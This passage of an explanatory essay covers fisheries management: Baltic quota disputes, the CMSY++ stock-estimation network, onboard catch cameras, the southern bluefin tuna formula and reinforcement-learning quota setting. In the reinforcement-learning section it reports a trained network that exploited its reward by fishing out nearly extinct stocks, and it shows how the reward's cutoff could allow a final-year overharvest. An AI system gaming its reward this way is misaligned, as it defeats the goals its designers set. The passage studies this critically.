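Rainer Froese, a fisheries scientist at the GEOMAR research centre in Kiel, applied the argument to Europe in a 2025 *Science* article on the western Baltic Sea, where cod and herring have collapsed. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES) advises on catches there, the European Commission proposes quotas, and national ministers decide. GEOMAR's *Why Europe's Fisheries Management Needs a Rethink* (2025) summarises the criticism that ICES repeatedly predicted more fish than there turned out to be, that the Commission often proposed higher quotas than ICES advised, and that the ministers usually approved or raised the Commission's proposals. In some years the quotas exceeded the fish in the water. Boats often caught less than their quota because the last fish cost more to find than they were worth, so the quotas no longer limited the catch.

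The 2019 cod quota fits this description. Stockholm University's *When Will They Ever Learn?* quotes the advice from ICES, which expected fish hatched in a single year, 2016, to make up 83 percent of the catch. ICES therefore suggested the lower end of its range, 5,867 tonnes. The Commission proposed 7,340 tonnes, and the ministers settled on 9,515.

In *Has European fisheries management systematically failed?*, Zimmermann, Kraus and Kempf (2025) of Germany's Thünen Institute, which advises the government on fisheries, reject the charge. They agree that the forecasts were too optimistic but deny that this was intentional. Fertiliser run-off and warming have spread water without oxygen through the deeper Baltic, and models fitted to past conditions could not account for the change. They write that ICES has corrected for systematic errors since 2020 and that ministers set cod quotas below its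 advice from 2020 to 2023. They add that fishing no longer has a significant effect on the area's cod and herring.

They also report a check of 63 stocks in 2025, in which predicted spawning biomass differed from the following year's figure by three percent on average. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because overestimates and underestimates can cancel in an average, and a collapsed cod stock gets no more weight than a thriving one. The following year's figure is also an assessment estimate, made before much later data was available to correct it. Edgar and colleagues found that the errors in depleted stocks emerged over a decade or more.

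The two sides may be describing different years. Ministers exceeded the advice for 2019 and, according to Zimmermann and colleagues, went below it soon afterwards. They exceeded it again for 2025. ICES advised at most 24 tonnes of western Baltic cod, but ministers allowed 266 tonnes of bycatch so that boats could keep fishing for flatfish, according to Coalition Clean Baltic's *NGOs to EU decision makers*.

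Froese wants an independent body, as free from politics as a central bank, to set limits that ministers may not exceed. Zimmermann and colleagues reply that ICES already gives independent advice, and that a binding scientific limit would be undemocratic. They argue that science cannot determine whether the Baltic should have more cod or more sprat, or how many fishing businesses should survive a slow recovery. They are right about the choice between cod and sprat, but that does not justify a quota larger than the stock. Both points would still apply if the independent body were a computer program.

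### Estimating a stock from its catches

Hilborn also complained that the study of 230 stocks left out the worst-off fisheries, because about half of the world's stocks have no assessment. For many of these stocks, the only long record is the catch. *New developments in the analysis of catch time series* (Froese, Winker and colleagues, 2023) presents CMSY++, a program that estimates biomass from that record and uses a small neural network in one step.

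The network helps with an ambiguity in the logistic growth curve. Let $x$ be the biomass as a share of the carrying capacity $K$. A catch $C$ that exactly matches growth satisfies $C/\text{MSY} = 4x(1-x)$, and solving for $x$ gives

$$x = \frac{1 \pm \sqrt{1 - C/\text{MSY}}}{2}.$$

If the catch is half the MSY, $x$ is either about 0.85 or about 0.15. A small catch can come from a large stock that few boats fish, or from a small one that many boats have nearly fished out. To select between the two values, the network classifies the stock as above or below half of $K$ at the start, in an intermediate year and at the end. It uses features such as the overall shape of the catch record and its slope in the first and last years.

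The program then widens each of the network's estimates into a range. For a depleted stock with a catch of half the MSY, the range is 0.11 to 0.42. The program then uses conventional statistics to search for growth rates and carrying capacities that fit both the catches and the ranges. Froese and colleagues call the network a "convenience-add-on" and tell users to replace its estimates with local knowledge wherever they can.

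They trained it on 400 stocks, using catch and abundance data from official assessment reports. To test it, they repeatedly held back a random 5 percent of the stocks, trained it on the rest and counted how many of the held-back stocks it classified correctly. They also ran it on 24 simulated stocks whose true biomass they knew.

| Point in the record | Correct on held-back real stocks | Correct on simulated stocks |
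|---|---|---|
| Start | 68% | 48% |
| Intermediate year | 91% | 67% |
| End | 91% | 52% |

The network was about as accurate as a coin toss at determining whether the simulated stocks were now above or below half of $K$, which is the question that matters most for a quota. It classified three of the four stocks that had been depleted throughout as healthy at the end, and the program then estimated their biomass at around twice the true level. The network also made the opposite error, mostly with stocks that had recovered.

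Froese and colleagues reply that they designed the simulations to be extreme. In real records from fifty years ago, low catches usually meant a lightly fished stock, whereas half of the simulated stocks began with low catches and few fish. This reply is reasonable, but the real stocks were also a favourable test, because Froese and colleagues chose ones whose catches and biomass largely followed their equation and cut some records short where catches fell for other reasons. They warn that the method will not work where catches change because of new protection, a shift in demand or warming water. Northern cod after 1992 is such a case, since a closed fishery has almost no catch whether or not the stock is recovering.

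UBC Institute for the Oceans and Fisheries' *AI-powered data-limited stock assessment method more accurate than 'gold standard'* makes a bolder claim in its title. The claim appears to rest on a comparison in which the growth curve behind CMSY++ followed catch and abundance records from 94 stocks better than the curves of more complex models did. The comparison did not involve the network, and Froese and colleagues call it "preliminary and qualitative". Froese is also a leading critic of those complex models, so an independent test would be more convincing.

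Users can also trust the output too much. *Data-Limited Stock Status Assessment of Bonga Shad* (2026), a study of two fish stocks in the Gulf of Guinea, had data on both catches and an index of abundance based on catch rates. The index fell while catches rose, so the researchers concluded that the index might be unreliable and preferred the results from catches alone. They may be right, but rising catches and falling catch rates can also precede a fishery's collapse, so they may have dismissed a real warning. Off Newfoundland, by contrast, scientists gave weight to catch rates that held up while the stock shrank.

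### Whether a trained model inherits old errors

If past assessments overestimated depleted stocks, a model trained on them should generally learn to overestimate such stocks too. How much of the bias it learns depends on what it is trained to predict and which years its training data cover.

CMSY++ is partly protected from errors in its training data because its network gives only a yes-or-no answer. If the data overstated every stock by 11.5 percent, the label would change only for stocks whose true biomass is between about 45 and 50 percent of $K$. If the data doubled the size of a stock at 10 percent of $K$, the stock would appear at 20 percent and still be correctly labelled as below 50 percent. A network trained to predict tonnes would learn the doubled figure.

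Froese and colleagues calculated the labels by fitting their own simple model to the catch and abundance data in the reports, rather than copying the official estimates. The official model's errors therefore affect the labels when the abundance data are themselves the output of an assessment, but not when they come straight from a survey. Szuwalski (2019) criticised a study of climate and fisheries on related grounds, arguing that fitting simple growth models to the output of more complex ones can produce apparent changes in MSY that result from the mismatch between the models.

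Edgar and colleagues found that the bias was concentrated in the last year of each assessment, so labels for earlier years should be fairly accurate, but the final-year label is suspect. A developer could drop the last few years of every training record, but would lose the most recent data. Developers could also usefully train one copy of a model on estimates as scientists first published them and another on the later corrections. The difference between the two models' outputs would directly measure the inherited bias.

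Smoothing can also introduce bias. *Abrupt declines in fish productivity often precede stock collapses in marine fisheries* (2026) uses biomass series from a global database of stock assessments. The researchers acknowledge in the methods section that assessment models may smooth away real sudden shifts, but they consider the risk small for most of their stocks because the underlying models are flexible. A network trained on smoothed histories would still learn from fewer crashes than actually occurred.

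The evidence does not show that CMSY++ is optimistic overall. *Assessing the sustainability of reef and demersal fish stocks in Northwest México* (2026) cites several studies in which the CMSY family tended to underestimate biomass compared with other methods for stocks with little data. Inherited bias is evidently neither the only error in these estimates nor the largest.

The test on held-back stocks cannot detect inherited bias, because the held-back labels come from the same process as the training labels. If that process misjudges a certain kind of stock, the test counts the network as correct when it repeats the mistake. The 91 percent measures agreement with Froese and colleagues' own model. Only evidence from a source that shares none of that model's assumptions, such as a well-designed survey, could reveal an error common to the model and the network.

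### Checking cameras against the dock

Independent evidence is easier to get when AI counts fish that people can also see. SEVENSEAS Media describes a system that identifies and counts 12 species, including five kinds of salmon, in video from Pacific Northwest rivers. Anyone who doubts a count can watch the video. Cameras on fishing boats, paired with software that identifies the catch, offer a similar check on what crews report. Better catch records would improve every kind of assessment described above.

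The Leibniz Centre for Tropical Marine Research (2026) warns that an onboard camera system may confuse similar species unless experts have labelled its training images and the images cover varied lighting. Even a small error rate can distort the count of a rare species. Suppose a boat catches 900 fish of a common species and 100 of a rare lookalike, and the software misidentifies 5 percent of each. It records 45 common fish as rare and 5 rare fish as common, so it reports 140 rare fish, 40 percent more than the boat caught. If the rare species has a tight quota, the boat may have to stop fishing early.

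The centre took part in a European project that drew up a framework for such tools. *Towards Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence for Marine Research, Fisheries and Environmental Management* (Fernandes-Salvador, Borja and colleagues, 2026) organises the framework under three headings. The first covers cost and law, including whether small-scale fishers can afford the tools. The second covers how people collect, share and look after data. The third requires developers to validate the whole processing chain, from raw images to final figures, against more than one source of truth.

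As one check, the centre recommends comparing automated catch analyses with manual port sampling, in which people identify and measure part of the catch as boats unload. The samplers work separately from the camera system, so they are unlikely to make the same mistakes. The comparison would expose the error in the example above only if it covered each species separately, because the total of 1,000 fish is correct.

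Port samplers see only the fish that crews bring ashore, and Rose and Walters suspect that Canadian boats threw small cod overboard before the northern cod collapse. If a camera misses discarded fish, its figures will agree with the samplers' and both will be too low. Checking discards requires an observer on the boat, or a person who reviews a random selection of the footage recorded from the moment the net comes up.

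## Southern bluefin tuna: a quota set by an agreed algorithm

Since 2012, a formula has set the catch limit for southern bluefin tuna. It is the closest precedent for delegating a quota to a machine, although it uses no AI. The countries that fish for the tuna agreed to the formula before they knew what quotas it would produce, and its result applies unless they decide otherwise.

Southern bluefin tuna are long-lived, range across the southern oceans and are mostly eaten as sashimi in Japan. The Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT), whose members include Japan, Australia and Indonesia, sets one total allowable catch (TAC) for the whole stock. Polacheck and Davies (2008), in *Considerations of the Implications of Large Unreported Catches of Southern Bluefin Tuna*, count seven years, 1998 to 2003 and 2007, in which the members could not agree on a TAC. In 1998 and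 1999 Japan raised its own catch for what it called an experimental fishing programme. The CCSBT attributes the breakdown to conflicting views about the state of the stock and to the lack of any agreed way to turn scientific advice into a quota. Its scientists began work on a formula for doing so in 2002. Kurota, Hiramatsu and colleagues (2010) subtitled their account of that work, *Developing a management procedure robust to uncertainty for southern bluefin tuna*, "a somewhat frustrating ...".

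### Testing rules before adopting one

Management strategy evaluation (MSE) starts with the objectives. "Rebuild the stock" is too vague to test, so the members have to name a target stock size, a year to reach it by and the chance of failure they will accept.

Scientists then build operating models, which are simulated fisheries. Each fits the past data, but they make different assumptions about things nobody knows, such as how many young a depleted stock produces. For southern bluefin, *A scientific alternative to moratoria for rebuilding depleted international tuna stocks* (Hillary, Preece and colleagues, 2015) describes a range of scenarios from pessimistic to optimistic.

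Next, the analysts test every candidate harvest control rule in every simulated fishery. The program generates imperfect survey and catch data from the simulated stock and passes only those data to the rule. The rule sets a quota, a simulated fleet catches it, and the stock grows or shrinks before the next round. After several simulated decades, the analysts compare what each rule did with the true state of the stock, which they know only because the stock is simulated. The members use these results to choose a rule, which they adopt in advance along with the exact data and statistics it will use. Fisheries scientists call the whole package a management procedure.

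The 1,000-tonne stock from the discussion of maximum sustainable yield (MSY) can serve as a small example. Suppose scientists propose three rules and imagine three fisheries, all starting at 500 tonnes. In the first, the growth rate $r$ is 0.4 and the surveys are accurate. In the second, $r$ is 0.2. In the third, $r$ is 0.4 but every survey is 50 percent too high. The table gives the size at which the stock settles, with the yearly catch in brackets, both in tonnes.

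| Rule | Expected growth | Slow growth | Surveys too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed quota of 90 tonnes | 658 (90) | collapse | 658 (90) |
| 20% of the estimated stock | 500 (100) | dwindles towards zero | 250 (75) |
| 10% of the estimated stock | 750 (75) | 500 (50) | 625 (94) |

The 20 percent rule gives the largest catch if the scientists' expectations are right. The 10 percent rule is the only one that keeps at least half the stock in all three fisheries, but it reduces the catch in the first by 25 tonnes a year. MSE quantifies that loss, but the members still have to decide whether to accept it.

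### The Bali Procedure

The members adopted their first working formula, the Bali Procedure, in October 2011. At the time, their scientists estimated the spawning stock at between 3 and 7 percent of its original biomass, according to CCSBT's *Resolution on the Adoption of a Management Procedure* (2011). The formula used an aerial survey of young tuna and the catch rates of Japanese longliners, boats that trail thousands of baited hooks.

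The target was to rebuild the stock to 20 percent of its original spawning biomass by 2035, with a probability of 70 percent. Scientists tuned the rule by adjusting it until the stock reached the target in 70 percent of the simulated runs. That percentage matches the real chance of success only if the simulated fisheries, taken together, represent the real one fairly. The CCSBT secretariat records that the members received a range of options with different rebuilding times and caps on quota changes, so they kept the choice of how fast to rebuild.

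The formula sets the TAC for three years at a time. It can change the TAC by at most 3,000 tonnes, which gives boat owners some stability, and it makes no changes smaller than 100 tonnes. In the first three-year period, the members allowed the TAC to rise by the maximum, from 9,449 tonnes to as much as 12,449, but they spread the increase over the three years and made the last step depend on a new calculation.

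### The Cape Town Procedure and its 2025 calculation

The aerial survey later stopped, which left the formula without one of its inputs. In 2019 the members adopted a replacement, the Cape Town Procedure, which has set quotas since 2021. CCSBT's *Bali Procedure (2011-2020)* gives the Cape Town Procedure's aim as a 50 percent probability of reaching 30 percent of the original spawning biomass by 2035. The new procedure also keeps the older aim of a 70 percent probability of reaching 20 percent.

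One input is still Japanese catch rates, as a four-year average. The other two come from genetics. In gene tagging, scientists take tissue from two-year-old tuna, release them, and look for the same DNA among three-year-olds harvested a year later. In 2017 they released 6,480 fish, sampled 11,932 the next year and found 67 matches, or about 0.56 percent of the sample. If the 6,480 tagged fish were the same share of their age group, there were about 1.15 million two-year-olds. The third input, close-kin mark-recapture, compares the DNA of adults landed in Indonesia with that of juveniles landed in Australia. The more adults there are, the less likely a sampled adult is to be the parent of a sampled juvenile, so the number of family pairs indicates how many adults there are.

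The CCSBT combines the three in one line:

$$\text{TAC}_{\text{next}} = \text{TAC}_{\text{now}} \times \left(1 + \Delta_{\text{rate}} + \Delta_{\text{kin}}\right) \times \Delta_{\text{young}}.$$

CCSBT's *Total Allowable Catch and its Allocation* (2025) shows the calculation for 2027 to 2029. Gene tagging gave an average of about 1.83 million two-year-olds. Anything between 1 million and 2.6 million leaves the TAC alone, so $\Delta_{\text{young}}$ was 1. The close-kin data added 0.008. The catch-rate index averaged 1.99, well above the 1.42 at which it begins to raise the TAC, and contributed

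$$\Delta_{\text{rate}} = 0.9 \times \left(\frac{1.99}{1.42} - 1\right) \approx 0.361.$$

Together, these would have raised the TAC of 20,647 tonnes by 37 percent, or 7,633 tonnes. The cap limited the increase to 3,000 tonnes, for a new TAC of 23,647 tonnes. Without the catch rates, the increase would have been about 170 tonnes.

The designers made the formula respond more strongly to low numbers of young fish than to high numbers. If the gene-tagging average fell to half the lower threshold, $\Delta_{\text{young}}$ would cut the TAC by 65 percent, whereas an average of double the upper threshold would raise it by only 19 percent. But the 3,000-tonne cap applies to cuts too. It was almost a third of the TAC in 2011 and is about an eighth of the new one, so as the TAC grows, the largest cut the formula can make becomes a smaller share of it.

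The formula does not divide the fish among countries. In 2025, Japan and Australia each had 35.6 percent of the TAC, and Indonesia had 5.8 percent. Indonesia asked for a larger share that year, citing fairness to developing countries, but members left the shares unchanged, as Mongabay's *Indonesia falls short in bid to increase its share* (2025) reports.

### When members may depart from the formula

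The 2011 resolution lets members set a different TAC if they have information that the formula does not already use, but not simply because a country dislikes the result. The procedure also has "exceptional circumstances" provisions for conditions the simulations did not cover, such as a catch-rate index outside the range that 95 percent of the simulated runs produced.

Under a procedure the members agreed in advance, the scientific committee checks the data, the biology of the stock, the behaviour of the fleets and the size of the catch each year. If it finds an exception, it judges how serious the exception is and advises the members, who decide. The CCSBT rules out using these provisions for "tinkering". If the danger is overfishing, the formula's TAC should become an upper limit and the committee should recommend a cut of at least "x%", with x to be set by an urgent new assessment.

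The committee first faced the question in 2012, when the aerial survey found very few young tuna. It did not change the total allowable catch (TAC) because the simulations had included runs of poor breeding years. After later exceptions, it asked for more data or a new formula, but again did not change the TAC.

The 2025 exceptions were harder to dismiss. *Evaluation of exceptional circumstances* (Preece, Davies and Hillary, 2025), a review from Australia's national science agency, reports that the catch-rate index had risen above every earlier value since 1969 and stood at the edge of the range tested in 2019. Japanese boats now fish in fewer places and months, and the statistical model used to fill the gaps had predicted high catch rates in places where nobody had fished. The boats may also have begun to keep more small tuna. The review recommended further study of the index but no change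 to the TAC, because the index pointed to a growing stock. In 2026 the CCSBT scientists decided that the latest catch-rate figure was exceptional, but they also kept their advice because the index pointed to growth. The members then confirmed the 23,647 tonnes.

That reasoning is partly circular, because it uses a high index to call the risk low when the worry is that the index is too high. Catch rates can hold up while a stock shrinks, so managers ought to be more suspicious when a fleet contracts to fewer grounds. The scientists also have their 2026 assessment, which puts fishing mortality at about 55 percent of the level associated with MSY. That leaves room for error, though the assessment uses the catch rates as well.

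### The catches that nobody reported

In 2006 an independent panel compared sales at Japanese fish auctions with official catches and found far more southern bluefin on sale than had been reported caught. The records were hard to interpret because some fish passed through two markets, some were frozen for years, and supermarkets bought others directly. The panel could not agree on one estimate and produced two, but Polacheck and Davies put the discrepancy at about 178,000 tonnes between 1985 and 2005. The commission's scientists assume that Japanese longliners took a significant part of it. Japan acknowledged a substantial unreported catch for 2005, and the commission cut Japan's quota by about half. TRAFFIC, which monitors the wildlife trade, later told the commission that seven years of reduced quotas had made up for only about 10 percent of the excess.

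By then the members had adopted an earlier formula that relied on the Japanese catch rates, but they never used it. If crews recorded all their hooks but left some of the tuna out of their logbooks, the recorded catch rates would be too low. When the crews began to report honestly, the rates would jump, and the formula would raise the quota even though the number of fish had not increased.

Scientists corrected the old catch rates by assuming that a quarter of the unreported fish were caught on recorded hooks. They estimated the true 1994 longline catch at 2.66 times the reported catch, so the correction raises that year's catch rate by about 44 percent. They thought any share from a quarter to three-quarters was realistic, and three-quarters would raise the rate by about 125 percent.

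Polacheck and Davies checked for false catch rates by comparing crews' logbooks with the records of observers on board. The crews' rates were no lower than the observers', which suggests that much of the hidden catch came from trips outside the legal season or grounds. A surveillance flight in 1996 had found at least 50 longliners in a closed area, 40 of them Japanese. If most of the hidden catch came from such trips, the catch rates were sound and only the total catch was wrong. Preece and colleagues still listed the question as unresolved in 2025.

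The present procedure is better protected against false catch reports. The CCSBT included plausible illegal catches in the simulations it used to test the Cape Town Procedure, and since 2018 it has required members to count discarded and recreational catches against their quotas. The genetic inputs do not depend on logbooks. But people exposed the earlier false reports by checking the fish markets, not by using a formula, and there has not yet been deception on that scale under the present procedure.

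### How much of the recovery the procedure explains

Measured by total reproductive output, the stock doubled from a low of 10 percent of its original level in 2009 to about 20 percent in 2020. CCSBT's *Chairman's report of the Thirtieth Meeting of the Extended Scientific Committee* (2025) explains that the scientists have used this measure, which gives older fish more weight, since 2017. The CCSBT's summary of the Bali Procedure suggests that the stock quadrupled, from about 5 percent of the original spawning biomass in 2010 to about 20 percent in 2020, but those two figures appear to come from different measures.

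The estimate rose to 23 percent in 2023 and 28 percent in 2026. The 2026 figure is about 99 percent of the level that would produce MSY, and the scientists expect the stock to reach the 30 percent target by 2028, seven years early. But their range for 2026 is wide, at 21 to 37 percent, and its lower end is no higher than it was in 2023. The biomass of fish aged ten and over rose only from 22 to 23 percent of its original level. The latest estimate in a series is also the most open to revision, as the phantom recoveries in other stocks showed.

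The formula cannot have started the recovery, because the low point came two years before the members adopted it. They had already cut the TAC to 9,449 tonnes for 2010 and 2011. The end of unreported fishing may have helped even more. Between 1994 and 2005, that fishing pushed catches over the agreed quotas by about 133,000 tonnes, or 11,000 tonnes a year, which is more than the entire TAC in 2010. If most of it stopped after 2006, that relieved the stock more than any formula could have. Tuna also mature slowly, and a fish that hatched in 2012, the first year of quotas under the Bali Procedure, turned ten only in 2022.

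The procedure probably stopped the members from raising catches as fast as the stock recovered. The TAC more than doubled between 2011 and 2024, but in steps small enough for the stock to keep growing. The same countries had been unable to agree on any TAC for much of the previous decade. Nobody can say how many of the extra fish are due to the procedure, because there is no second southern bluefin stock managed without a formula for comparison.

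### The whaling commission's unused formula

The International Whaling Commission (IWC) had a tested formula much earlier. It paused commercial whaling in the 1980s, partly because its scientists could not calculate safe catches with the methods they had. They tested several proposed procedures on simulated whale populations and chose Cooke's in 1991, according to the Norwegian Computing Center's *Documentation of CLA*. It became the core of the Revised Management Procedure, which calculates catch limits from past catches and estimates of abundance. Hammond and Donovan describe eight years of development and extensive tests against errors in both kinds of data.

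In its *Resolution on the Revised Management Scheme* (1994), the IWC accepted the procedure as scientifically complete but declared that it should not be implemented yet, because members first wanted an inspection and observer scheme. They had just learned that the Soviet Union had under-reported its catches, including blue, humpback and right whales. They never completed the wider management scheme, and the moratorium remains.

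The tuna countries all wanted to keep fishing and needed to agree on a catch limit, whereas members of the International Whaling Commission (IWC) disagreed about whether anyone should hunt whales at all, which a catch limit could not settle. Japan left the IWC in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. The IWC does not permit this hunt, but the Fisheries Agency of Japan publishes catch limits for it that its scientists calculate in line with the procedure the IWC commissioned.

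### What simulation testing leaves out

Tuna managers elsewhere are adopting the approach. Two Pacific commissions will apply a shared interim procedure to Pacific bluefin from January 2027, according to *WCPFC23 adopts new management rules for Pacific bluefin tuna* (Ligaiula, 2026). A tested rule is much safer than an untested one, but management strategy evaluation (MSE) can compare only the rules that people propose.

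In the miniature example, another possible rule was to take 30 percent of whatever the survey shows above 420 tonnes, and nothing when it shows less. This rule would also have kept at least half the stock in all three fisheries. Compared with the 10 percent rule, it would have raised the catch from 75 to 84 tonnes in the first fishery and from 94 to 100 in the third, and lowered it by about one tonne in the second. Nobody proposed this rule, so it could not be selected in the test, but reinforcement learning (RL) might have found it.

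The simulations also have gaps. If the growth rate in the example is really 0.08, all three rules in the table eventually wipe out the stock, and nobody could tell from the results. For southern bluefin, most of the unforeseen problems have involved data. According to a footnote, the Cape Town specification had no procedure for parts of the catch-rate calculation if boats stopped fishing in some area and month. In 2020 scientists traced an unusually high value in the index to this kind of gap, and they later replaced the statistical model. The pandemic also stopped gene tagging that year. The formula gives a missing year no weight, but by 2025 nobody had evaluated how the gap affected the formula's performance.

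Members can also weaken the formula without changing it. In 2024 they reduced funding for gene tagging to save money, and no simulation had included the resulting changes to the data. Preece and colleagues say that if the changes continue, scientists should develop and test a new procedure. The members have scheduled a review for 2027 to weigh the cost of each survey against what it contributes.

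Gene tagging will soon matter more. Once the close-kin data show that the adult stock has reached its target, the 0.9 in the catch-rate term falls to 0.005, and the close-kin term shrinks to one twenty-fifth of its strength. The designers did this to keep quotas steady in a healthy fishery. Until the adult stock falls below the target again, only a shortage of young fish in the gene-tagging data can make the formula cut the TAC substantially.

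## Fishing quotas learned by reinforcement learning

Scientists simulate nature in ever greater detail but still choose among rules that "would fit on index cards", as Montealegre-Mora, Lapeyrolerie and colleagues put it in *Pretty Darn Good Control* (2023). Yet a manager who picks one of ten quotas each year has ten billion possible sequences to choose from over a decade.

Montealegre-Mora and colleagues used reinforcement learning (RL) to search more widely, training neural networks to set catches in four simulated fisheries. A partly different team later did the same for a simulated lake fish in Alberta, under three different objectives. In four of the seven tests, the networks did no better than a rule containing one to three numbers. They did clearly better in the other three, but each time they also had information that the simpler rules lacked.

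### The simple rules

Constant escapement is a harvest control rule that fixes how many fish to leave in the water. The fleet catches everything above that level, and nothing if the stock is below it. For the 1,000-tonne stock that illustrated maximum sustainable yield (MSY), with a growth rate of 0.4, the fleet leaves 500 tonnes, the size at which the stock grows fastest. Those 500 tonnes grow to 600 by the next season, and the fleet catches 100. If a bad winter leaves only 480 tonnes, the fishery closes for a year, the stock grows to 580, and the fleet catches 80 tonnes the season after.

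A constant-mortality rule takes the same share of the stock every year. A share of one-sixth also gives 100 tonnes in a normal season. After the bad winter, boats under this rule would still catch 80 tonnes, but nine years later the stock before fishing would still be below 575 tonnes, compared with its usual 600.

For a single stock with random growth, constant escapement is the best possible rule under certain conditions, a result that *Asymptotic Analysis of Empirical Dynamic Programming in Infinite-Horizon Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) relies on. But few managers use it outside salmon fisheries, because it closes the fishery whenever the stock falls below the escapement target. Most American fisheries combine constant escapement with a fixed exploitation rate, lowering the rate when the stock is small. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues left these combined rules out for simplicity,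 so they tested their networks against weaker rules than the ones managers use.

### Four simulated ecosystems

The simplest ecosystem had one fish species, a fixed number of predators and a tipping point beyond which the stock drops to a much lower level. The other three ecosystems each had three species, which Montealegre-Mora and colleagues call X, Y and Z. X and Y compete, and Z eats both. In the most complex ecosystem, the growth rate of X also halved over the first hundred years, as a rough stand-in for climate change.

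Each network had two layers of 64 artificial neurons and trained in about an hour or less. Every simulated year, it received the exact size of each population and chose an exploitation rate for each fished species, which the fleet carried out exactly. For comparison, Montealegre-Mora and colleagues tuned the simple rules by trying many settings, with up to 2,601 combinations when the fleet caught two species. They then ran each finished rule 100 times for 200 simulated years, stopping early if any species came close to extinction.

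| Ecosystem | Species fished | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One species | X | The network matched constant escapement; constant mortality did considerably worse |
| Three species | X | All the rules did about equally well |
| Three species | X and Y | The network did best, then constant mortality, then constant escapement |
| Three species, with slowing growth in X | X and Y | The same order |

In the one-species case, the network learned, without anyone suggesting it, the rule that specialists expected to be best, which is a useful check on the method. In the next row, a rule with one number in it did as well as the network, so that result gives managers no reason to use a network.

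When fleets caught both X and Y, most of the runs that ended early did so because Z was dying out. Nobody fished for Z, but the fleets were catching its food. The simple rules set the catch of X from the size of X alone and the catch of Y from the size of Y alone, so fishing continued while Z starved. The network reduced the catch of both when Z became scarce. A manager using constant mortality could also protect Z by fishing at 80 percent of the highest-scoring rate, but the fleets would catch considerably less.

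At least part of the network's advantage therefore came from knowing how many predators there were, but nobody tested a hand-written rule that used the same information. When Montealegre-Mora and colleagues plotted the network's choices, they found something close to constant escapement, except that the amount left in the water depended on the other species. A committee could write down and debate a rule like that, such as leaving a fixed extra amount of X and Y whenever Z falls below a set level. If the written rule performed nearly as well, managers would have little reason to accept a network that is harder to inspect, although RL would still have been useful for finding the idea.

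### What the reward counted

The reward was the total catch, minus a penalty if any species fell to 0.05 or below. Unfished populations in the simulations mostly ranged from 0.5 to 1, so this threshold meant a decline of 90 to 95 percent. For a run that ended with a near-extinction in year $T$, the score was

$$R = \sum_{t \le T} \text{catch}_t - \frac{100}{T}.$$

A run that reached year 200 safely received no penalty. Converting the penalty into fish shows how large it is. In the three-species ecosystems, X or Y could supply at most 0.25 a year at its full growth rate, before losses to predators and competitors.

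| Year of near-extinction | Penalty | Equivalent in years of maximum catch from one stock | Later years of catch lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 20 | 180 |
| 100 | 1 | 4 | 100 |
| 200 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |

Both reasons to keep a species alive weaken during the run, because the penalty shrinks and so does the future catch that a collapse would destroy. A falling penalty may help training, because an untrained network tends to crash the stock early and then receives a strong signal. But Montealegre-Mora and colleagues meant the penalty to represent conservation goals beyond sustained catches, and it is hard to think of such a goal under which losing a predator matters only a tenth as much in year 200 as in year 20.

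The score excludes everything after year 200. Suppose X lives alone and its stock is 0.75 at the start of the final year. The usual catch of 0.25 would leave 0.5. A catch of 0.69 would score 0.44 more and leave 0.06, just above the threshold, so it would bring no penalty, random variation aside. The network could not time such a catch for the final year because its inputs did not include the year. A developer might well add the year later to help a network deal with a changing climate, which would also make this timing possible.

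The results did show one perverse incentive. In the one-species ecosystem, the network learned to fish hard at some very low stock sizes, where constant escapement would close the fishery. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues think it probably learned this early in training, when near-extinctions were common. If a stock is about to cross the threshold anyway, the network will be penalized whatever it does, and catching the last fish adds to its score. As the network improved, it rarely encountered such small stocks, so further training did not correct the behavior. Smoothing the network's output turned these stray values into a general rise in fishing below a certain stock size.

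Montealegre-Mora and colleagues give more weight to the fact that the network stops fishing across a wide enough band just below the escapement level. With perfect counts and compliance, a simulated stock seldom falls below that band. A real one might, after a disease outbreak or several years of bad surveys, and the network would then be making decisions in conditions it had rarely encountered in training. The simplest protection is a fixed rule, which the network cannot override, that closes the fishery below some stock size.

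### Retraining for every altered ecosystem

Montealegre-Mora and colleagues also checked whether their results depended on a lucky choice of parameters. They randomly changed the most complex ecosystem's growth rates, predation rates and other parameters, with typical changes of between 4 and 20 percent. They created 100 altered ecosystems at each level of change, and the networks still outperformed constant escapement on average.

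The test used a newly trained network for each altered ecosystem, so it shows that the training method works in many similar ecosystems, but not whether a network trained in one of them would cope with another. A manager whose model is somewhat wrong needs to know whether it would. The comparison also left out constant mortality, the stronger of the two simple rules in that ecosystem. A more informative test would train one network, freeze it and run it in all the altered ecosystems alongside both simple rules.

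The term "model-free", which describes their training method, can make this gap easy to miss. A model-free method learns only from the results of its actions, without using the fishery's equations directly, but those results come from a simulator built on the equations. If the equations leave out a parasite, the network's training will too. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues accept this and expect that networks will probably need training on a range of models before they can be used successfully in fisheries.

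The network never received the growth rate of X, so it could respond to the slowdown only through the population sizes, which it received exactly and without delay. In *Dynamic harvest control rules for fish stocks with time-varying productivity*, Collie, Bell and colleagues (2026) studied conventional rules that adjust the fishing rate as a stock becomes more or less productive. These rules perform better when little time passes between measuring the change and adjusting the rate. A fixed rule is preferable when assessments take longer, or when the change is weak compared with normal variation in the number of young fish. The network's success with slowing growth in X may therefore be partly due to perfect and immediate data.

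### Walleye lakes in Alberta

*Using Machine Learning to Inform Harvest Control Rule Design* (Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues, 2025) tests RL on a more realistic problem and against stronger competing methods. Alberta manages about 30 lakes for walleye, a freshwater sport fish, by setting a total allowable catch (TAC) and distributing special licences by lottery. Walleye breed erratically, so each simulated year has a 2.5 percent chance of producing 10 to 30 times the usual number of young. Each run lasts 1,000 years to include about 25 of these events.

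The simulation followed 20 age classes, but the rules received only what a net survey might provide. Every rule except the constant rate used a biomass estimate with a random error of about 10 percent. One of the two networks also received the average weight of the fish, with a similar error. Average weight helps because biomass alone does not distinguish many small fish from a few large ones. Training covered six million simulated years and took just under two hours on a commercial graphics chip.

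The main competitor was the kind of rule that the Canadian government recommends. If $B$ is the estimated biomass, the exploitation rate is

$$U = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } B < X_1, \\ Y\,\dfrac{B - X_1}{X_2 - X_1} & \text{if } X_1 \le B \le X_2, \\ Y & \text{if } B > X_2. \end{cases}$$

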